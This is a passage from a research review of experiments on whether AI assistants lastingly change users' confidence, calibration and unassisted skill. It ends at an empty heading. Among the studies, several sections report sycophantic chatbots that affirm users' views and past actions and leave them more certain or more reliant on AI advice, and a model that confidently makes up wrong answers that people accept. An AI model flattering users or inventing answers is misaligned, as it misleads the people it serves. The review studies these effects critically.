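A study of drift also has to randomize people or teams rather than tasks. METR randomized tasks, so the same programmer worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others. This can't measure drift, because the programmer brings any lasting effect of the AI to both kinds of task.

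| Design | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned use:** a random half of the participants get the assistant | The average effect of getting the assistant and, with a delayed unassisted test, whether the effect outlasts use | Effects that take longer than the study, or effects on people who would not enrol |
| **Assigned abstention:** a random half of current users stop | The tool-removal cost at first, then whether judgment recovers compared with people who carry on | What users would be like if they had never started, drift that does not reverse, or effects on users who refuse to stop |
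| **Staggered adoption:** people or teams start on different dates | The effect of length of use, separately from calendar date, if the dates are random and some people are still waiting | Long-run effects once everyone has started, or a clean effect if people choose their own dates |
| **Panel survey:** the same people answer questions repeatedly | How reported beliefs, confidence and habits change, and in whom | The cause of the change, a steady effect of length of use, or lost ability as distinct from a changed use of the scale |
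| **Log analysis:** researchers study records of conversations | What people ask for, hand over and question while using the assistant | Unassisted judgment, checking done elsewhere, or the reason that behaviour changed |

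## Single-session experiments on confidence and unassisted performance

Although single-session experiments can't show whether an effect lasts, they do show how an assistant changes people's confidence and their next few unassisted answers.

These experiments support the claim that AI help can leave people slightly worse at working alone immediately afterwards. The evidence that it makes them overconfident is more mixed and varies with whether they are judging themselves, the AI or the two together.

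### Help of any kind

Even before chatbots existed, people misjudged how much outside help contributed to their performance. Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021), in *Harder Than You Think*, ran eight experiments with 2,440 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, covering general knowledge, memory for events and problem solving. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. Both conditions likely improve accuracy by giving people a moment to notice that they are stuck, which an AI summary above the search results does not do.

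Search engines have a similar effect. Colombatto and colleagues cite several studies in which searching online inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. Some of the overconfidence seen after AI help may therefore not be specific to AI.

### Overestimating a score earned with AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each problem before answering. They estimated several scores before they started and again at the end.

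| Score out of 20 | Average guess before | Average guess after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT's score by itself | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Own score without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | Not tested |

Participants overestimated their score with ChatGPT by about three and a half points, which the paper rounds to four. Most of that error was present before they saw any problems, when they expected to score 16. Their prior expectations pulled their later estimates toward that number, as Moore and Healy's model predicts.

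The table also suggests that participants overestimated their scores mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT. They thought it would get about four more problems right than it did, which would lead them to overestimate any score earned by copying its answers. Their estimate of what they could do alone didn't change after an hour with ChatGPT. It was about two points above the average of 9.45 in an earlier sample who took the same test without AI, so they may have been overrating themselves from the start.

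An error about a joint score can still cause harm. If Ana, the loan officer, thinks her assistant catches nearly all forged payslips when it catches three-quarters of them, she will approve loans that she should have checked. But she may judge her own ability accurately, in which case training her to be less confident in herself would not correct her mistake about the assistant.

The performance gain in this first study was also less certain than it looked, because Fernandes and colleagues had no group working without AI. Instead, they compared their participants with the earlier sample of 3,543 people, whom other researchers had tested. In their second study, they fixed this by splitting 500 new recruits into groups with and without ChatGPT. They also promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates, in case people had not been trying.

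The AI group still scored higher, with 13.3 against 9.7 for the group without AI. The AI group guessed it had scored 17.1, which was 3.8 points too high, and the other group guessed 13.6, which was 3.9 too high. AI had raised people's scores and their guesses by almost the same amount. Confidence in individual answers was a similarly poor guide to which were right in both groups, with a sensitivity of 62% with AI and 61% without, where 50% is chance.

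The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only five of those with it, mostly for finishing too fast, which weakens this comparison. It is still better than the comparison with the earlier sample, and it does not support the idea that AI increases overestimation. Koch, who treats these studies as the most direct evidence available, says the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. That matches the first study, where the estimated bias was about twice as large as in the earlier sample, but not the second.

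People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2 in both studies, and accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Because participants rated their own understanding, it may reflect only a general tendency to rate oneself generously.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

A person can also show overconfidence by answering a question they should have declined. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5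 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

In the first four experiments below, people could ask for the AI's answer, while in the last it appeared automatically. Where money was at stake, people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
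|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: automatic, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only the second experiment measured confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, close to their average confidence, while those with AI were right 10% of the time. Participants didn't rate their confidence as a probability, so it isn't strictly comparable with accuracy, but the 66-point gap among those with AI is too large for that to explain. Low ratings attached to "I don't know" don't explain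 the difference in confidence between the groups either. Even if everyone who declined a question had rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers without AI would have averaged only about 36.

Money helped a little. People asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. Accuracy among those with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. With reminders before each question, they also said "I don't know" about six percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but money made a similar difference with or without AI. Even with money, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than those without it in every experiment.

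The fall in "I don't know" answers could still be sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out. The participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to defeat the model. Under the payment rule, answering raises the expected payment whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a person who thinks an AI is right three times in four should never decline to answer. With a good model, always answering with the AI's advice would often have worked. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

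Across the experiments with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Both groups should have known the same amount about films, so on roughly one question in five, people with AI gave a wrong answer when they could have given a right one. Some of them must have dropped a correct memory or a good guess in favour of the AI's answer.

Wrong advice doesn't always raise confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant began to give false answers about videos in the third round, and accuracy fell considerably because people typically accepted them. Yet their confidence was nearly the same with or without an assistant. The difference may be due to how much information people had to work with. The film questions left most people with little confidence of their own, so an AI answer could raise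 it a lot.

Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. Colombatto and colleagues removed one key step from each AI-written event plan. People who asked for the plans or relied on them wrote more detailed plans of their own, but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A detailed answer that omits something important is probably closer to what Ana will see at work than an answer that is entirely wrong.

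### Agreement and certainty

Chatbots can also raise users' confidence by agreeing with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people were split into four groups. Three discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was told to affirm their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. The fourth talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added models from other companies.

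Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot also became more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Moore and Healy found that people can have this kind of overconfidence without overestimating their own test scores. Researchers also can't score greater certainty about gun control as an error.

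The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of facts. Some chatbots only validated or disagreed, while others also gave facts. The one-sided facts changed attitudes and certainty, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the validation but left the one-sided facts would therefore make the product less pleasant without much changing its effect on people's beliefs. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so they had little reason to doubt what they heard.

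Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were in the right.

### Time that AI seems to save

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. This is easier to check than most self-assessments because a clock supplies the right answer.

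*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the time people expected AI to save on small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, with the time it did save. Of the 2,691 participants, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and other groups did the tasks. The predictions implied that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, largely because of the time it took to type the request.

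As with the logic problems, most of the error was in people's predictions about working with AI. They predicted they would take 99 seconds alone and took 94, but predicted 43 seconds with AI and took 86. They were less accurate about effort, and expected working alone to be harder than it was.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether experience would correct the mistake. They had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were more inclined to believe that AI was faster. This is one cycle of the feedback loop that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose, in which use leads to more use and misplaced confidence grows with it. The experiment took place within one session, and nobody knows whether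 the effect would last until the next day.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first version of the METR experiment on programmers. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects. The tasks averaged two hours, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer.

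The developers never did the same task both with and without AI, so they could not compare the two directly. METR (2026), discussing a later survey on AI and productivity, warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, so part of the developers' error may also come from putting a percentage on a vague impression.

The measured slowdown is out of date. Soon afterwards, one of the developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models needed vastly less guidance and that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were larger because developers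 held back the tasks AI would have helped with most. A developer who still believes AI saves 20% of their time could now be right without having become any better at judging the saving.

### Working alone straight afterwards

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on how people perform immediately after losing access to an AI assistant. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% in the group that had worked alone throughout. They also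 skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people who couldn't do fractions passed only with the AI's help. The rule removed 26% of the comparison group and 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak solvers among the AI users.

The second experiment excluded participants based on a short pretest without AI, and the two groups lost similar shares. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared at the same point. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment found the same general pattern in reading comprehension.

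How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the AI, so a difference in motivation could explain some of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

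People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the six-point difference probably has another cause. One explanation is missed practice, because the comparison group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. But missed practice is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because those who had asked for answers fell 11 points from their own pretest while the comparison group rose by one. Losing the tool without warning may also have annoyed or unsettled people.

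Low stakes may have added to the effect. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lost persistence, but participants may have skipped questions only because they had no incentive to try. Ten cents was enough to change behaviour on the film questions, so it would be worth repeating this experiment with payment for correct answers.

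*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. The AI users scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster during the task. Those who delegated to the AI scored lowest. With about 26 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

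This result is more relevant to a trainee than to Ana. The developers in the AI group learned a new skill less well than the others, rather than losing one they already had. A bank that gives assistants to recruits might end up with officers who never reach Ana's January score, even if Ana's own score doesn't change.

### Why help might raise confidence

The first candidate mechanism is fluency. When an answer is easy to follow, people take that as a sign that it is right or that they understand the subject. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raising confidence without improving resolution worsens the Brier score whenever confidence is already too high. If fluency is the main cause, shorter and plainer answers should reduce the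 problem. But Koch also cites work in which explanations improved people's judgment of themselves by making it easy to see where their reasoning differed from the model's.

People may also mistake the AI's help for their own ability. Couples and colleagues divide up what they remember, which psychologists call transactive memory, and they can confuse what their partner knows with what they know. This mechanism is the most relevant to drift in self-confidence because it would lead people to overrate what they can do alone. The clearest test so far is evidence against it. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues gave the same estimate of their unaided score before and after using ChatGPT. But they had to write a message for every problem, and Fisher and Oppenheimer found that this kind of active step made people more accurate. People may be more likely to credit themselves when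 they use autocomplete or automatic summaries, which require no action from them.

A third possibility, which Marcoccia and colleagues favour, is that having an answer available lowers people's threshold for responding, meaning how confident they must be before they answer. Suppose a person's threshold is 40%. An AI could make them answer more often by raising their confidence from 30% to 76%, or by lowering their threshold to 20% while their confidence stays at 30%. The film experiments fit either account, but confidence rose so much that the rise alone could explain the results. Researchers could separate the two by comparing people with and without AI who report the same confidence. If those with AI still answer more often, their threshold is lower.

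The distinction matters once people work without the AI. Confidence in the AI's answers should disappear when it stops giving them, but a lower threshold is a habit that people could carry into unassisted work. They could also carry over a confident manner picked up from the AI. Koch reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone.

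In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch also summarises, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. Someone who grows overconfident after months with an assistant might therefore start to use it less, and a developer who watched only for rising dependence would miss the change.

### Old models and paid volunteers

Several of these results depend on how good the AI was. GPT-4o got about 14 of the 20 logic problems right, and participants expected it to get about 17. If they had used a model that got 19 right and still guessed 16.5 for their own score, they would have underestimated themselves. Better models will therefore remove some of the overconfidence found in 2024 and 2025 without any change in users. Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people who rarely see a mistake have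 little reason to look for one.

The effects on unassisted performance depend less on which model is used. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the correct solutions, so a more capable model would have behaved much the same.

Most of the participants were online volunteers doing a short task for a small payment, which was £0.30 in the film experiments. People with no stake in the answer will copy from an AI more readily than a loan officer who is accountable for the decision, and incentives reduced copying in the one set of experiments that varied them. Hidden AI use on Liu and colleagues' final problems could also have made the harm look smaller or larger, depending on which group did more of it. Carelessness among volunteers can't explain all the results, though, because the developers in the METR trial were professionals earning $150 an hour and they also misjudged their own speed.

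### From one session to many

None of these experiments measures drift. Most tested people within an hour, with no baseline from before regular AI use and no delayed unassisted test. The developer trial lasted longer, but it randomized tasks instead of people, so it could not measure drift either.

Whether the effects add up depends on persistence, the share of an effect that is still there at a later date. Suppose each working day with an assistant lowers a person's unassisted score by *e* points, and a share *p* of the accumulated effect remains the next day. After *n* days, the total is

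$$e\,(1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{\,n-1})=e\,\frac{1-p^{\,n}}{1-p}$$

In the fraction problems, *e* is six points. If none of the loss carries over from one day to the next (*p* = 0), it stays at six points from the first day to the end of the year. If a tenth carries over, the loss levels off at 6.7 points, and if half does, at 12. If nine-tenths carried over, it would approach 60 points, which is absurd, so either the daily effect would have to shrink or *p* must be lower. This calculation is only an illustration, because lost skill with fractions doesn't compound like debt and people adapt. But single-session studies estimate *e* and leave *p* unknown, so their results are compatible with almost any long-run outcome.

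If the effects accumulate, AI users should fall further behind a comparison group on delayed unassisted tests over the months, and those who mostly ask for finished answers should fall furthest behind. Users' estimates of their own unaided scores might not change, as happened with the logic problems, in which case overestimation would grow by exactly as much as the scores fell. Users should also say "I don't know" less often on tests taken without AI. No one has checked this yet, because the film experiments counted such answers only while the AI was available.

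Repeated use could also correct these errors, since people who work with an assistant every day have more chances to see it fail, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a little experience made participants' estimates of the time AI saved less accurate. In the study by Becker and colleagues, developers had only lowered their estimate of the time saved from 24% to 20% after about fifteen tasks each.

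## Randomized studies that follow people for days or weeks

To find out whether the effects of single sessions add up, researchers have to test the same people more than once while controlling their use of AI. Studies that have done this don't show a steady decline in judgment. Unassisted accuracy may have fallen over a month in one study, but it rose slightly in another, and three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot did not noticeably raise people's opinions of themselves. The study with the most alarming headline did not randomize its participants, and none of the studies combined months of use with a delayed unassisted test.

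### A month of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI about fake news teaches people to spot it on their own. They recruited 105 people through Prolific and analysed 67, after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group.

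Participants did three sessions of about 40 minutes, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had the same steps:

1. Judge alone whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, are real or fake.
2. Discuss the same four items with a chatbot, then judge them again.
3. Judge four new items alone.

The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o with web search, to argue for the correct answer. They had already removed the items it got wrong, so its advice was reliable. With its help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

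The main result comes from the third step, where accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that persuasive AI undermines independent judgment in the long term. But participants took this test minutes after using the chatbot. The first step of each later session is a much better test of drift, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks.

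| Unassisted test | Time since last session with the chatbot | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of session | Minutes | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |
| Start of session | None before week 0, then two weeks | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |

(The first interval follows from the test statistic in the paper.)

The second row is compatible with no change or with a fall as large as the headline figure. Each test had only four items per person, so luck affected the scores a lot, and the study would probably have missed any real change smaller than about 12 points. Accuracy at the start of the session was 3.4 points higher in week 2 than in week 0, which also looks like noise.

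The two rows also have different baselines. Participants had not yet used the chatbot at the start of week 0, but by the end of that session they had just spent half an hour hearing how to check pictures and sources. If those tips briefly improved their judgment, some of the 15.3-point fall would be the loss of that temporary gain.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall at the end of sessions reflects short-term dependence on the AI or mental fatigue, and that people partly recovered between sessions. This is plausible, but the study can't establish that the two falls differ. The gap between them is 8.5 points, with an interval of about −4 to +21 if the two estimates are treated as independent.

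Fatigue can explain the fall in scores only if people were more tired, or more bored, by the third session. If they were equally tired at the end of every session, all three final scores would be lower, but there would be no downward trend. They could easily have been more tired or bored by then, since they were doing the same task for the same flat fee of $8. Almost all of the fall was on fake items, which is consistent with boredom as well as dependence. Spotting a fake means looking for flaws, so someone who has stopped looking will miss fakes but still call most real pictures real.

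Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a no-AI group would help separate these explanations. Its members would need an equally tiring task in the middle of each session, such as looking up the same items in a search engine. If their final scores also fell by 15 points, the chatbot would not be the cause. A group that only took the tests would be less tired by the end than the AI users, so the comparison would exaggerate the harm.

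Participants rated their confidence in every judgment from 0 to 100%, but the main analysis covers only accuracy. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether calibration changed.

The open-ended answers contain a hint that it did. Eighteen of the 67 participants at first doubted that the AI had taught them anything but said by the end that it had. Average unassisted accuracy did not rise over the month, so some of them were probably wrong. However, the categories are loose, since the paper quotes the same answers from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

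### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. The fourth had a much larger sample, 1,364 US adults, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group talked to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, another to a version that stayed neutral, and a third to a version that challenged them. The last group had no AI and only filled in surveys at the start and end.

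People in the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, so that automatic approval could do harm. About 84% of people in these groups completed all twelve conversations.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. Differences are in standard deviations, and a *p*-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

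| Outcome | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Leaning towards AI over close friends and family for advice | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.72 |

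The interval for the first result runs from about −0.05 to 0.17, so the chatbot could have inflated people's self-ratings slightly at most. Participants also reported after each conversation how certain they were of their own view. Their certainty stayed level or declined slightly over the three weeks and did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

These comparisons would miss any effect that both chatbots had. If talking through a problem with any AI makes people think better of themselves, self-ratings would rise in both groups. A comparison with the no-AI group could reveal such a shared effect on self-ratings and humility, but not on certainty, because people without conversations had nothing to rate after each session.

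### Why overconfidence did not grow

In the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, one short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people more certain and more inclined to rate themselves above average. One might therefore have expected twelve conversations to have a larger effect.

The difference in subject matter is probably the best explanation. In those experiments, one-sided facts changed people's certainty more than validation did. A chatbot can supply plenty of one-sided facts about gun control but few to support someone's wish to drop a friend, because its only information about the friendship comes from that person. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot but no more certain.

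Timing could also matter. A single-session experiment measures self-ratings minutes after the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the three weeks. A boost that faded overnight would appear only in the single-session experiment. But fading can't explain the result for certainty, because participants rated their certainty right after each conversation.

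The study may also have given beliefs little chance to build up. People chose from 16 topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it probably didn't affirm the same view many times. The loop that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose depends on such repetition. A stronger test would use a chatbot that remembered a person's grievance and discussed it with them every evening.

Participants in this study also did not take a test or guess a score, so the results cover how people rate themselves and how sure they feel, but not whether overestimation or calibration changed. Researchers could find out whether a boost in self-ratings fades or never happens by asking the same self-rating question right after a session, the next morning, and at the end of the study.

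### What did change

People in the sycophantic group shifted towards the AI for advice. Participants on average still preferred close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Average satisfaction with social life was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so that result deserves less weight than the shift in advice-seeking.

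Neither result looks much like slow drift. The preference for AI advice appeared early and stayed at about the same level for the rest of the study. Of the ratings participants gave after each session, only how understood they felt by the AI rose over time, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' definition of behavioural drift includes where a person goes for advice. This choice could later affect judgment, because a sycophantic chatbot is less likely than a friend to object to a bad plan. The sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice than the other two chatbots. But the study did not measure whether people made worse decisions, and participants spent as much time with others as before, so they still had friends who could disagree with them.

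### Unassisted tests at school

Education researchers have answer keys, which let them measure unassisted performance more directly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomized whole classes and held four 90-minute sessions during the autumn term of 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a maths topic, and students practised with the help assigned to their class, then sat an exam without help.

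One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores below are out of 100 and are adjusted for differences between the groups. The last column comes from a survey after each exam, reported in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

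| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | How well students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 | – |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 | About the same as the textbook group |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 | Better than the textbook group |

GPT Base lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17%. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, the drop was 3.5 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

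Students took the exam straight after practice, so this was not a delayed test. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that much more work is needed on long-term learning (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Students were still learning each topic, so the fall most likely means they learned less, not that they lost a skill.

The four sessions offer a rough check on whether bad habits grew. In the first session, 67% of students' opening messages to GPT Base either repeated the question or asked for the answer, compared with 62% in the fourth. Most students seem to have used it to get answers from the start, with no sign of growing dependence, even though it got the answer right only about half the time.

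Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not report doing worse. This is weak evidence that they failed to notice, because their scores fell by only about a fifth of a standard deviation and the survey could have missed a drop in perceived performance nearly that large. The result for GPT Tutor is firmer, since those students rated their own performance higher than the textbook group rated theirs but did not score higher.

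### A gain that partly lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, added the delayed test that the Turkish trial lacked. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly decided which computer labs could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and 205 students came back about a week later for a longer test and another essay, also without AI. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests, and no one reported studying for them.

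Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without access, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which averaged 50.0%. The later difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068), and the two effects do not reliably differ.

Persistence, the share of the effect that remained, has a wide range of plausible values. It also depends on the scale. It is 54% in percentage points and 75% in standard deviations, where the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.21. The two figures differ because scores varied less on the second test, which had ten questions instead of five. A study of drift should state in advance which scale it will use.

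Some students with AI cheated on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Neither the supervisors nor the students reported any cheating on the delayed test a week later, so hidden help is unlikely to explain the difference that remained.

This study consisted of one short session with AI, followed by a week's wait. It measures how long a single effect lasts, which the single-session experiments did not, but it doesn't measure what happens when people use AI every day. It also tested facts that students had just learned, and an experienced loan officer's skill at reading accounts might fade or recover at a different rate.

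### Why the results point in different directions

The Middlebury students gained from AI, while the Turkish students with GPT Base lost. Much of the difference is probably due to how they used it. At Middlebury, 56% of the students with access asked the AI to explain concepts, while the Turkish students mostly asked for answers.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used the AI. On the first essay, graders rated students who had the AI write for them 1.5 standard deviations above students without AI. A week later, writing unassisted, they scored slightly below the students who had not had AI. Only about six students had the AI write for them, and they had chosen to use it that way, so the comparison is weak by itself.

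Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes list six, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, steering learners towards explanations or hints raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their news study, where participants tended to do better afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions. But they checked 21 conversational strategies in a small sample, so some of these correlations are probably due to chance.

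How long people spend on the work also matters. The Middlebury students used nearly all of their 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, but a student using AI at home might stop after ten. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as the others did equally well.

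Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. Unassisted performance can therefore drift up as well as down. Contractor and Reyes also mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved later unassisted work among senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Ana may be more like the senior lawyers than like a student.

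### Missing gains as well as losses

Like the Turkish students, who barely noticed their losses, the Middlebury students barely noticed their gains. Those with AI rated their knowledge of the topic almost the same as those without it, both on the day and a week later.

They also guessed their scores on the final test. Students without AI guessed 37.8% and students with AI guessed 37.2%, while the actual average was 51.2%. Both groups underestimated their scores, the AI group by slightly more because it had scored higher. In Turkey, students with GPT Base scored lower than the textbook group but didn't feel they had done worse, so they probably overestimated themselves more.

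In both trials, people's performance changed while their self-assessments stayed roughly the same. If that also holds over months, a survey that measures only people's confidence would miss a decline in their skills.

Students who were allowed to use the AI learned to judge its effect more accurately. They put the effect on their final score at 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while students who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 points. In Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, a little experience made people more inclined to believe that AI saved time. The Middlebury students may have judged better because they had just taken a test without AI and knew how hard they had found it.

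### Longer trials

Researchers have run some longer trials, but length alone doesn't allow a trial to measure drift. Contractor and Reyes describe a 12-week chess training programme in which one group received AI tips at key moments and the other could also ask for tips whenever it liked. Chess is well suited to studying decision quality because a computer can score every move. But both groups had AI, so the trial compares two ways of offering help and can't show how either group would have developed without AI.

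*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI in some sessions and taught without it in others. The tutors may have carried what they learned from the AI into the sessions without it, which would make the two kinds of tutoring look more alike than they are. The paper recommends keeping each student on one kind of support for the whole study, ideally for several months, and measuring progress with outside tests.

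Comparing short studies with long ones is an easier way to look for effects that build up over time. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that study length made no significant difference to AI's effect on learning. This is only weak evidence against effects building up quickly in either direction, because long and short studies also differ in their subject matter, tests and students.

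### Taking the assistant away

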